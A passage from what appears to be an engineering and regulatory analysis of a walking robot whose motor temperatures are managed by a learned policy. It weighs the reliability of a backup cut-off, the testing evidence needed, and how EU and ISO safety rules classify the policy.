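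A calculation shows what that costs. Suppose the cut-off is as reliable as the annually tested interlock described earlier, which had a 0.2 per cent chance of being broken when needed. If the policy lets a motor reach the trip point only once in ten years, the yearly chance of unprotected overheating is:

0.1 × 0.002 = 0.0002, or 0.02 per cent

This figure is right only if the policy works as promised. If the company gives the policy no credit, it assumes that a motor is always about to overheat, and the yearly chance rises to 0.4 per cent, the chance that the cut-off fails during the year. That is twenty times higher but still within performance level d, and the higher figure remains valid when the company retrains the policy.

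The argument for level D fails if the robot needs the policy to reach its safe state. If the policy has to lower the robot to the ground before the power goes off, the policy is performing part of the safety function, and that part belongs at level A1. The company would need a separate lying-down routine that engineers can verify, or another way to protect people from a falling robot.

If the company relied on the policy alone, it would have far too little evidence of safety. Ségas and colleagues' two runs, each lasting until the battery was empty, took about six hours in total, whereas confirming the failure rate in ISO 10218 would take about 770 robot-years without a dangerous failure. Formal verification might replace some of that testing if the network were small.

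Under the definition in the European Union's 2026 amendment, AI that only optimises performance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. If a cut-off shuts the robot down when the learned policy overheats a motor, the failure is harmless as long as the robot can stop without falling on anyone. Without the cut-off, the same failure could cause a fire, so the policy is a safety component even if the company describes it as a way to extend walking time.

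Under the narrow reading of "self-evolving", a robot with a frozen policy would need no outside assessment unless another listed category covered it. Without such a category, the high-risk rules would not apply either, because they cover only the listed categories. The company could then assess the robot itself, even though this design has the weakest evidence, but it would still have to show that the robot meets the general safety requirements.
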